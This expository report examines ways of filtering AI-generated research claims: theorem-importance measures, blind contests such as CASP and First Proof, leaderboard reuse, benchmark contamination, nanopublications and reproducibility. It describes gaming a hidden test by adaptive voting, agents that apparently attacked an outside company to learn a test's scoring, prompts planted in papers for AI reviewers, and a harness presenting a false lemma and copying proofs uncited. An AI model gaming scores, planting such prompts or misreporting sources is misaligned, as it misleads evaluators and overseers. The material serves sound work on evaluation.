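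A program can also count how many later proofs use a theorem, and in a Lean library this count is exact. But trivial facts such as *n* + 0 = *n* would rank near the top, and an AI system could inflate the count by writing 10,000 theorems that use one another. A count of uses in independent projects would be harder to inflate.

Every new theorem starts with no follow-up work. The unit distance result attracted it unusually fast. The example in Alon and colleagues' paper gave a lower bound with an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. By June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cited two further collections of certificates. All this work concerns the same problem, so it does not yet show that the idea is useful elsewhere.

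Another possible sign that a theorem matters is how much it shortens existing proofs. If its proof takes 200 lines and it saves 30 lines in each of 40 other proofs, the library shrinks by 40 × 30 − 200 = 1,000 lines. This measure would reward a general idea that replaces many separate arguments. But a producer could pad the old proofs first, and AI-written code is often repetitive already. *Beyond the Library* reports that its formalization of the unit distance disproof has 14,831 lines, while a rival version that assumes the same two outside results has about 33,000. Replacing the longer version with the shorter one would save about 18,000 lines without adding new mathematics. A program should therefore tidy both versions before it compares them.

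Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose an expert needs a hint of *k* bits and then time *t* to reconstruct the proof. Without the hint, the expert could try all 2^*k* possibilities, so Gowers takes the difficulty to be roughly 2^*k* + *t*. He guesses that the unit distance disproof needs fairly short hints. "Look for a counterexample" might take one bit, though he would count it as more in this case because almost everybody believed the conjecture. A program could estimate difficulty by giving the hints to a fixed AI model instead of an expert, but this wouldn't measure importance, since an arbitrary question about a 900-digit number can be very hard and still interest nobody.

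Asking a language model to rate the result is cheaper and works on the day it appears. The model was trained on a great deal of writing about which mathematics people admire, so its rating should capture some of their taste. It can also overrate results. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, some runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 concluded that any one of OpenAI's ten August results could support a case for a Fields Medal. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most striking October claims, it called the claim a serious hallucination. Neither answer establishes how important the mathematics is.

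Authors can influence such ratings through their wording. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on published papers that contain prompts aimed at AI reviewers. A company could go further and train its model to write papers that the rating model scores highly.

All these measures would probably rank Hardy's digit theorem near the bottom, so they could help editors set aside obvious junk. They are much less reliable for choosing between serious results, especially once producers know the scoring rule. Tao suggests that journals use automatic filters to catch inadequate verification, missing attribution and incoherent writing. These filters are safer because the honest way to pass them is to check the proof, credit earlier work and explain the argument, which is what editors want.

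### Understanding and storage

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in 1994 that mathematicians' success should be judged by whether their work helps people understand and think about mathematics more clearly, not by a "production quota" of theorems. By that standard, a verified proof that nobody has read has not yet succeeded. Tao similarly proposes that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, even with a formal proof.

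The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, released in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, makes 23 recommendations. It asks authors to disclose their tools, search for earlier work that deserves credit, and supply formal proofs where feasible. It leaves credit and responsibility with people, and says that assessing a result's depth and significance takes specialized knowledge. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped write it, told The Washington Post (2026) that such judgments may become a larger part of a mathematician's job.

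Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, agrees with Emily Riehl that formal proofs should be compulsory for results obtained with AI. He would also require authors who use AI to write their own explanations and publish the prompts and software they used. He says this double standard is fair because these authors have done less of the work. Acuaviva and Acuaviva share Timothy Chow's worry that penalizing honest authors will lead others to hide their use of AI. They want authors to disclose that use, but would judge the theorem by its content.

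One reply to Thurston's standard is that a theorem may be useful before anyone understands its proof. Someone who needs a particular bound can find it in a library and apply it, even if no earlier reader called it important. The mistaken announcement about GPT-5 in 2025 supports this, because the published solutions were of no use to Bloom's list until a machine found them. The unit distance proof also drew on number theory developed for other purposes.

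Storing results works well for a formal proof with a faithful statement, but badly for the 58% of October's results without Lean proofs, because anyone who wants to use one has to check it first. That is a good reason to put the verified results first, as Townsend suggests. Storing results is also compatible with Tao's rule about publication. A proof could be kept in Palomar, the registry of Lean-verified mathematics that he lists as useful new infrastructure, until someone understands it well enough to write a paper.

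Tao has another objection, which storage does not address. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses that guide exploration. Mathematicians often learn more from failed attempts than from the final solution, so an early answer may stop them from exploring other routes. So far, the disproof in the unit distance problem has instead revived interest in the subject. That interest led Senger (2026) to release *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, work he had mostly done between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck. The best upper bound is still about *n*^(4/3), far above Sawin's lower bound of *n*^1.014, and the true growth rate is unknown.

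## How well do hidden test sets and blind predictions filter empirical claims?

Anyone can test a program that predicts protein shapes by trying it on proteins whose shapes its authors have never seen, though no proof assistant can confirm that its predictions match real proteins. With a hidden test set, the organizers already have the answers but withhold them. In a blind prediction challenge, participants submit predictions before the answers are known or released. In both cases, software can score thousands of entries against the same answers, so checking more claims takes little extra work.

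### Protein structures that nobody has published

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP, 2026) has run a blind contest in predicting these shapes every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organizers which structures they expect to determine soon. The organizers release the amino-acid sequences, and teams submit models of the folded proteins by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and participants may not contact them directly. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for about 150 targets.

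One of the standard scores is the global distance test. A program lines up the model with the experimental structure and finds the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is about the width of an atom). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a model with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent scores about 84 out of 100.

Assessors try to apply the previous round's measures but may add new ones, so the rules are not completely fixed in advance. This gives assessors some discretion after the predictions are in, but makes it harder for a team to tune its program to a single formula.

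CASP settled whether AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure prediction program, could predict protein structures it had not seen. A developer can make any program look good by choosing favourable examples or testing it on structures it was trained on. CASP prevents both because the organizers choose the targets and nobody has published the answers. The first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. CASP says that was the first year in which the competing methods got the overall fold of most proteins right. In 2020, many of AlphaFold 2's predictions were about as accurate as experiments, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. For the 2024 round, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* that the field had not missed the fold of any target.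 They also reported that predicting the fold of a single domain, a part of a protein that folds as a unit, was "nearly solved".

The same contest showed where these methods fail. Its organizers call immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, a major failure area for deep learning. They also found that programs that predict RNA structures did badly when no related structure was known. They chose harder targets of these kinds for the latest round, CASP17, which ended with a conference in Rome in November 2026.

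In the Xinhua report *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of an international protein structure prediction competition, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and picks the most promising of their structures. The report relies on information from the supercomputer centre, which was part of the winning team, and it gives rankings without accuracies. A team can come first without predicting accurately, so the rankings cannot show whether prediction of immune complexes has become reliable.

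### How much of a lead is luck?

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a system would answer half of all such questions correctly. Its score on this particular test will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. If 100 equally good systems take the test and their errors are independent, the best will score about 54% on average. The 4-point lead is pure luck. Real systems tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the lucky lead smaller, but the winner's score is still likely to be too high.

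This kind of luck is easy to limit if all the entries are fixed before anyone sees a score. For a single entry, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a score being off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of questions. With k entries, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every score is within

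√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

of the system's true accuracy. For 1,000 questions and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points for one entry, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. Because k appears inside a logarithm, a test can serve a very large number of entries.

### Learning the answers from the scores

The bound fails under adaptive reuse, when participants choose their next entry after seeing earlier scores. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, suppose a participant who knows nothing submits 101 sets of random answers. Each set typically scores within a point or so of 50%, but not exactly 50%. The participant reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so all 101 sets are now slightly better than chance on this test. For the final entry, the participant answers each question by majority vote among the 101 sets.

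That entry will score about 60%, but the participant would still get only 50% on new questions. The next table shows the effect of more guesses.

| Random entries before the vote | Margin if every entry were fixed in advance | Expected score of the vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6.4 points | 60% | 50% |
| 401 | 7.0 points | 69% | 50% |
| 1,001 | 7.3 points | 79% | 50% |

Each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the vote combines this information. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a leaderboard designed to resist it. Their leaderboard shows a participant only the best score so far. It scores each new entry privately and updates the display only if the entry beats the displayed score by more than a set step, say 1 point. The new score is rounded to the nearest step. Most of the 101 random entries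 would leave the display unchanged, so the participant would not know which ones to reverse.

Under the Ladder, honest participants don't learn whether a small change helped. Its mathematical guarantee is also weak for small tests, because the margin of error shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, rather than with the square root as it does for entries fixed in advance. With 1,000 questions, the guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice, though the Ladder may still work well against the attacks people actually try.

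The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in *Science* in 2015, gives more information to someone who has a training set as well as access to a hidden one. It works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for a number, such as the accuracy of a new model.
2. The program calculates it on both the training set and the hidden set.
3. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the model has not noticeably overfitted.
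4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden result with some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering and the organizers need new hidden data.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one record. If no single hidden question can affect the replies much, an analyst cannot fit a model to those questions. Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels they were supposed to predict. An analyst who used an ordinary hidden set to choose 500 of the variables got an apparent accuracy of about 63%. The reusable holdout gave the correct figure of about 50%.

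### Do reused tests still rank systems correctly?

Ordinary reuse of test sets has done much less damage than the voting attack suggests it could. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the public ImageNet test for years when Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test by following the original procedure. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test but that the ranking of the models hardly changed. Models that had gained on the old test generally gained at least as much on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old test, the later models should have lost their advantage on the new one.

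Most of the fall in accuracy probably came from a statistical bias in how the new test's builders matched the difficulty of the old images. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that this bias explained all but about 3.6 percentage points of the fall.

This is good evidence that a reused test can still identify the better method. But it comes from people who were trying to build better classifiers and could test only a limited number of ideas. An AI system that submits a thousand variants overnight, keeping whatever raises the score, is more like the participant with the random answers, and its developers may not know that it is doing this. Limiting such a system's submissions, or giving it a final test that it can take only once, is a sensible precaution.

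### How AI benchmarks go wrong

Developers can benefit from luck without submitting thousands of entries. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking people to vote between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested several private variants there and published only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants took the 1,000-question test above, the best would appear about 3 points better than it was. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be genuine, and testing the winner again on new questions would show how much.

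Tao sees the same selective reporting in much of the public evidence on AI and mathematics.

Contamination is a different problem, because a model that saw the questions during training can score well on its first attempt. Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Scale AI measured this by writing about a thousand new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic questions. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, though the leading models at the time lost little. OpenAI found in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether AI systems can fix software.

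OpenAI also found many mistakes in the tests that decide whether a repair works. It audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to fix errors in 42% of them.

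Errors like these matter more as systems improve. If a test of 1,000 questions listed wrong answers for 50 of them, a system that is right 60% of the time would be marked wrong on about 430 questions, only 30 of which it had answered correctly. A system that is right 98% of the time would be marked wrong on about 69, and 49 of those answers would be correct.

The scoring system also has to be secure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

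### Ten unpublished theorems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, avoids contamination in much the same way as CASP. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) shared ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anybody could try the questions, and nobody formally graded the results. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the second round, *First Proof Second Batch*, as a controlled test. According to *Nature*, it was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems missing from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

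The contributors' proofs were at most eight pages long and had never been made public. The contributors agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems, except through a service that would not keep the data, and wrote down in advance how hard and how original they thought each solution was. First Proof then ran four systems on its own cloud account, giving each 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three, from academic teams, were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to draft and check its work.

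The organizers had dropped two candidate problems after preliminary tests, and the models in those tests had solved none of the final ten. The results are therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary research problems that AI can solve.

The four systems produced 39 solutions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed, meaning that it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, this does not mean that any one system scored 70%. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the team behind the harness of that name, counts six of nine problems for ProofCouncil and four of nine for GPT-5.5 Pro. It leaves out one problem that ProofCouncil could not answer because of repeated timeouts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) includes that problem in the total, so even with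 expert grading, people have to agree on which problems to count.

### Why the test still needs referees

A program could easily have marked a yes-or-no answer, but a random guess would be right half the time. The proof is what matters, and the systems wrote theirs in ordinary mathematical language.

One problem shows how hard it would be to automate the grading. Take some non-negative weights that add up to 1, and keep each one independently with probability p. For which values of p do the kept weights always have at least a probability p of adding up to p or more? The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove it for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for any positive whole number k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for almost all p above 1/3.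 All three referees thought that this contained something new and deserved to pass with minor revisions, but a program comparing it with the contributors' answer would have marked it wrong.

On the same problem, another harness based its proof on a lemma that the referees showed to be false. It presented the lemma as a consequence of published work, but the papers it cited did not seem to contain it. Referees often found that AI solutions covered the easy parts in great detail and the hard parts only briefly.

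Hidden answers also don't guarantee that an idea is new. Richard Schwartz contributed a variation on a theorem he had published about paper Möbius bands. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. ProofCouncil copied parts of his argument almost line by line without citing him, which would have counted as plagiarism in a human submission.

The grading took a lot of expert time. The organizers recruited 30 referees, who judged anonymous solutions at a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all of them worked for both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. The computing cost about $9,100, or $234 per solution. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, on a main finding of the round: "how hard it is to check these solutions".

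The referees did not always agree either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tried to turn their reports into a test for automatic graders. It discarded the solutions of one error-prone system and kept only those of the others on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, three of them correct. Some of the disagreements were minor, such as whether a correct proof was flawless or needed better wording, but even reports that differed only in this way would make a poor answer key for a program.

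### A third round

First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems in October 2026. It introduced negative scores for wrong answers, so a system would score higher by submitting nothing than by wasting a referee's time with a wrong answer. Like requiring a working program with each vulnerability report, this rule puts some of the burden of a false claim on its producer.

*From Solvers to Research* gives the number of problems each system passed:

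| System | Developer | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | 3 |
| Humanize, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | Team led by Zhengyang Zhang | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra $36. Both had improved since June, but the problems and scoring rules had also changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra is weak evidence that it is the better system. Even if the two differed on only two problems, ProofCouncil would be ahead on both a quarter of the time by chance alone. The gap between nine and zero is much harder to explain by luck.

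Expert referees were still necessary. First Proof again brought in thirty, who judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

### What a good score certifies

A hidden test measures how a system performs on questions like those in the test, using the setup it was tested with. A small change in the setup can greatly change the score. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with two different harnesses. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently outside it.

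How well a hidden test set filters a claim also depends on the kind of claim. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a program to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Given one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, it ranked the one with pneumonia higher about 93% of the time on unseen images from the same hospitals, but only 82% of the time on images from a third system. The program could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common in one of them, so it could score well partly by recognizing the hospital. The first test showed that the program performed well on images from those hospitals, but not that it had learned what pneumonia looks like.

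Two systems that give the same answers get the same score, even if one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut. To tell them apart, a test has to include cases where the two methods give different answers. The third hospital's X-rays were such cases for the pneumonia program. CASP17 tried something similar with proteins that have few known relatives. A program that predicts shapes mainly by comparing related proteins should do badly on them, while one that has learned the physics of folding should do much better.

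## Can scientific claims be published in a form machines can compare?

A hidden test requires someone to have the answers already, and for most scientific findings nobody does. For example, no organizer could have a list of which mutations really cause epilepsy. A program might still filter such findings by comparing them with one another, but it would need the claims in a form it can compare, and scientists write them in ordinary language.

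### The parts of a nanopublication

A nanopublication is one scientific claim published as structured data, with a record of where it came from. Bucur, Kuhn and colleagues (2022), in *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing*, describe one based on a genetics paper titled "Mutations in STX1B, encoding a presynaptic protein, cause fever-associated epilepsy syndromes". It has three parts:

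1. The assertion expresses the claim as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Terms have their own web addresses, so that programs can tell when two claims are about the same thing.
2. The provenance records how the assertion came about. Here it identifies the genetics paper, quotes the relevant sentence and names the people who encoded it.
3. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when. On the current network it also includes a digital signature.

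A program then calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the entire content, and makes it part of the nanopublication's web address. Anyone who downloads the nanopublication can recalculate the hash and detect even a tiny change. *Publishing without Publishers* (2014) explains that this protection extends to linked nanopublications. If claim A cites claim B, A contains B's address and therefore B's hash, so A's readers can tell if anyone has altered B. To correct a claim, its author publishes a new nanopublication that replaces the old one.

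### What the encoding loses

A single triple is too simple for most findings, so Tobias Kuhn, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, and his colleagues devised a pattern with five slots. The epilepsy claim fills them like this:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | Human |
| Subject | STX1B mutation |
| Qualifier | Frequently |
| Relation | Co-occurs with |
| Object | Epilepsy |

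Each qualifier has a fixed meaning. "Always" means 100% of cases, "generally" at least 90%, "mostly" at least 50%, "frequently" at least 10%, "sometimes" at least 0.1% and "never" 0%. Put simply, the encoded claim is that in humans

P(epilepsy | STX1B mutation) ≥ 0.1.

The structured claim omits the fever and replaces "cause" with "co-occurs with". The referees' reports on the 2022 paper, published in PeerJ's *Review History*, include a complaint about both changes. The second change was deliberate. When a reviewer of the nanopublication suggested "contributes to", its author replied that the genetics paper had shown only a correlation. The structured claim therefore records that author's opinion of the evidence, which differs from the genetics paper's title.

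The formula doesn't express a correlation either, because it includes no comparison with people who lack the mutation. STX1B mutations presumably also "frequently co-occur with" brown eyes. The formula also leaves out the number of patients, the margin of error and the size of the effect beyond a rough minimum.

Encoding a claim can also remove its hedges. Another paper offered "evidence for regulation" of a protein by oxidative stress in rat brain cells. Kuhn's team encoded this as stress "generally" affecting the protein, where "generally" means in at least 90% of cases. The PeerJ referee did not find the 90% figure in the paper and objected that the encoding left out the artificial laboratory conditions. As with formal statements in Lean, a program can check that an encoding is well formed but not that it is faithful to the paper.

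### How authors and reviewers fared

In *Expressing High-Level Scientific Claims with Formal Semantics*, Bucur, Ceolin and Kuhn (2021) tried the pattern on 75 claims from randomly selected papers. It fitted 68 of them, and the other seven were simple enough to write as a single triple. They left out papers whose abstracts had no clear main claim, so the pattern would probably fit a smaller share of all papers.

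The study's four co-authors then encoded 25 of the claims independently and compared the results. All four agreed on the best encoding for only two claims before discussing them and for 21 afterwards. Before the discussion, at least one of them saw a mistake in 38 of the 100 encodings. They were experts using a system they had designed, so other authors would probably disagree more.

For the 2022 study, the team invited researchers who knew the technology to encode published claims for a special issue of the journal *Data Science*. Eighteen authors produced 15 submissions, with the help of 24 guidance sessions. Reviewers, who included the authors, left 165 comments, and the editors accepted all 15 submissions. In an anonymous questionnaire, the authors found the idea easy to understand (4.3 out of 5) but the slots harder to fill in (about 3). They were confident in their encodings (4.0) and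 interested in publishing more (4.05).

The PeerJ referee objected that a small, self-selected group had evaluated its own work, and wanted biomedical researchers to judge it instead. The objection is fair, because the study shows that willing experts can encode claims with a lot of help, but not that an ordinary laboratory could or would. Expert reviewers also accepted some very strong claims. One accepted encoding says that the relative size of the neocortex, a part of the brain, "never" affects the size of social groups, which no finite amount of data could establish because "never" means a rate of exactly 0%.

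### The size of the existing collections

On 4 May 2026 a public registry held 79,672 signed nanopublications from 616 people and programs, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026). Another registry on the same network, Nanopub Registry (2026), listed 87,631 in August. An archive preserves older ones, most of them unsigned. Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026) puts their number at about 11 million. It is itself a nanopublication, and its assertion contains two paragraphs of ordinary English, so a program can confirm who signed it but can't easily compare its content with anything else.

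The network contains far fewer independent scientific findings than these totals suggest. A single bot signed about 41% of the nanopublications that the registry could attribute to known accounts, and the ten most active signers produced about 87%. On 10 July, one of the five newest entries on Nanodash (2026), a site for creating nanopublications, stated a fact about a beetle's breeding time, and the rest were templates, definitions and a plan to collect samples. Kuhn (2026) also promotes the technology through his company, Knowledge Pixels, which hosts the registry that the May figures come from.

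The Open Research Knowledge Graph (ORKG) works more like a shared collection of tables. Contributors divide a paper into "contributions" and describe each one by properties such as its material, method and result. They can then put contributions from different papers side by side in a "comparison". ORKG's example compares estimates of COVID-19's basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026) turns nine rows of a printed survey table into nine contributions. This format keeps the numbers that the five-slot pattern discards, but it is most useful when several studies have measured the same thing.

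ORKG is also fairly small. A frozen copy in *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs ENgine* (2026) has 1.13 million triples, compared with 4.94 billion in OpenCitations Meta, a database of bibliographic details such as titles and authors. The live version has probably grown since then.

### Extracting claims with language models

Language models can extract claims from existing papers cheaply. *Drift Inspector* (2026) reports extracting 346,010 claims from 80,144 computational linguistics abstracts for about $40. Three of the researchers checked 136 claims that a different model had extracted for a smaller collection, and rated between 90.5% and 97.8% of them as good. At those rates, the larger collection would contain roughly 8,000 to 33,000 bad claims.

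People do not fully agree on what counts as a claim either. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three annotators labelled 60 sentences with an agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy. *RIGOURATE* (2026) reports near-perfect agreement on its 10,641 claims, but it compared a panel of models with the same panel minus one member, and removing one member rarely changes the majority vote, even when that vote is wrong.

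A paper's authors are better judges of what it claims. *ScienceMeter* (2025) emailed the first authors on 500 computer science papers and got 43 replies. Thirty-eight accepted a machine-written claim that their paper was supposed to support, but only 29 accepted one that it was supposed to refute. The lower number is worrying for anyone who wants to find contradictions automatically.

Classifying citations causes similar trouble. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) compares a model's labels with a person's for 150 citations. The person labelled 50 neutral, but the model labelled 11 of those as supportive or critical. If 900 of 1,000 citations were neutral, the model would mislabel 198 of them at the same error rate, about twice the 100 that really are supportive or critical.

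Models also confuse a paper's findings with its background. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) notes that they extract introductory remarks along with the results. If twenty papers mention the same old finding in their introductions, a program might count it as twenty separate findings. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found that most frontier models extracted data well when an expert wrote the instructions, but could have trouble with scientific context. They recommend that researchers settle the disputed cases.

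OpenEval, a project by Sina Booeshaghi, Laura Luebbert and Lior Pachter, extracted nearly two million claims from about 16,000 papers in the journal eLife and had an AI system evaluate them. According to The Transmitter's *The next unit of science*, the AI assessed 93% of the claims in a paper, while human reviewers covered 68%, and the two agreed 81% of the time. That agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side approved of a claim, because two reviewers who each approved 90% of claims at random would agree 82% of the time.

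### A contradiction search

Suppose three studies count how many adults get a headache after taking the same drug, and their authors publish the results in the five-slot pattern, using the qualifiers as defined above.

| Claim | Patients with headaches | Qualifier | Encoded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 100 | Frequently | At least 10% |
| B | 0 of 20 | Never | 0% |
| C | 60 of 100 | Mostly | At least 50% |

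The program first confirms that the other four slots match. Then, for each pair of claims, it looks for a rate that would make both true. No rate satisfies both A and B, or both B and C, so the program flags those pairs. Any rate of 50% or more satisfies both A and C, so the program treats that pair as consistent.

The program handles two of the three pairs badly. If the true rate were 12%, a study of 20 patients would find no headaches about 8% of the time, so A and B may differ only by chance. The difference between 12% and 60% is much too large to be chance, but the program misses it because "frequently" sets no upper limit. An ordinary statistical test on the original counts would have flagged A and C but not A and B. For numerical results, a table like ORKG's is therefore better than the logical pattern for finding contradictions.

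The search also fails if authors use different terms for the same thing. If C's author had created a new identifier for headaches, the program would not have linked C to A and B. This would happen often, because only 18 of the 128 terms that the 2021 study needed for its first 50 claims already had identifiers. Even a correctly flagged conflict, such as the one between B and C, doesn't show which claim is wrong. Both might be right if the patients took different doses.

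### Tracing what rests on a retracted claim

A program can also trace which claims depend on a retracted one by finding every claim that cites it, then every claim that cites those, and so on. On the nanopublication network, a retraction is a new nanopublication that cites the old one, which stays available but is marked as no longer valid. The hashes guarantee that each link still leads to the version its author cited.

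The search finds only recorded dependencies, and ordinary papers leave many dependencies implicit. *Claim Graphs for eLife Neuroscience Papers* (2026) maps the dependencies within ten papers and points out that a headline finding may depend on a parameter choice two steps back, which a reader of the text would not notice. The search produces a list of claims to reread. Some will still hold because they have other evidence or mention the retracted claim only as background.

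### Adoption and abuse

Few researchers publish claims this way, because they do the work and other people get most of the benefit. Another PeerJ referee asked what would motivate authors to write their claims in formal logic. The first researchers in a field to do so gain the least, since there are no other formal claims to compare theirs with. *Underspecified Scientific Claims in Nanopublications* (2012) suggested that complete formalization might be impractical for most claims, and proposed publishing partly formalized ones instead. Biodiversity is a more promising field because species already have standard names. Pensoft's *FAIRer knowledge with AI-friendly nanopublications at Biodiversity Data Journal* describes how authors can include nanopublications in their manuscripts.

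Cheap extraction removes much of the labour. For $40, the *Drift Inspector* team obtained about four times as many claims as the August registry held. Extracted claims still need common terms, and somebody still has to catch the errors. A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the structured claims and the paper's authors correct them before publication. An article in The Transmitter proposes publishing author-verified, machine-readable summaries alongside papers. Stocker, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the production and publication of machine-readable expressions of research findings*, would avoid extraction by having researchers produce findings in a machine-readable format from the start.

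The same tools also make it easy to mass-produce false claims. An AI system could publish thousands of them, each with correct syntax, a valid hash and a genuine signature. If they supported one another, a program that counted how many claims agreed would treat them as well established.

The nanopublication network tries to prevent flooding by giving each account a publication quota based on trust. A group of initial members shares a fixed amount of trust, and each trusted account passes 90% of what it receives to the accounts it endorses. An attacker who creates fake accounts can only split the trust already received among them. But every trusted account also gets a minimum quota, and an account needs only one ten-billionth of the total trust to qualify. An attacker whose account received a thousandth of the total could in principle endorse nine million fake accounts, each entitled to the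 minimum. The network's developers have not yet tested the system against deliberate attacks. Abolishing the minimum would prevent this attack but make it harder for honest newcomers to publish.

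## Which machine learning claims can be checked by rerunning or recomputing?

Most machine learning experiments are computer programs, so a reader with the right code, data and hardware can often test a claim by running the program again. The work required depends on the claim and on what the researchers released. A reader can check that a released model labels 79% of test images correctly by running it on those images, but checking that the training method usually produces such a model requires training several more, because the released one may be unusually good.

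The table starts with the cheapest kind of check and ends with claims that outsiders can't check. The costs are rough and assume $2 an hour for an H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU).

| Cheapest adequate check | Example of a claim | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the answer exactly | Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied with 48 multiplications | Under a cent |
| Rerun the authors' code | A released model gets a certain test score | A few dollars |
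| Train again with new random seeds | A small language model usually reaches a certain accuracy | A few dollars per seed |
| Rebuild the method from the paper | A method with no released code reaches a certain accuracy | About $120 per success with AI agents |
| None open to outsiders | A new scheduling rule saves Google 0.7% of its computing power | – |

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, used an AI model to sort 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, by what their authors had released. 33% had code, data and trained models available, and 44% had code and data but no trained model. Another 13% used public data but had no released code. Of the rest, half depended on something outsiders couldn't get and half had no experiments.

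### Exact recomputation

The first and last claims in the table come from AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in 2025. The user supplies a starting program and a second program called an evaluator. A language model proposes changes to the starting program, and the evaluator runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions and includes them when it prompts the language model for further changes. It can repeat this thousands of times without anyone reading the new versions.

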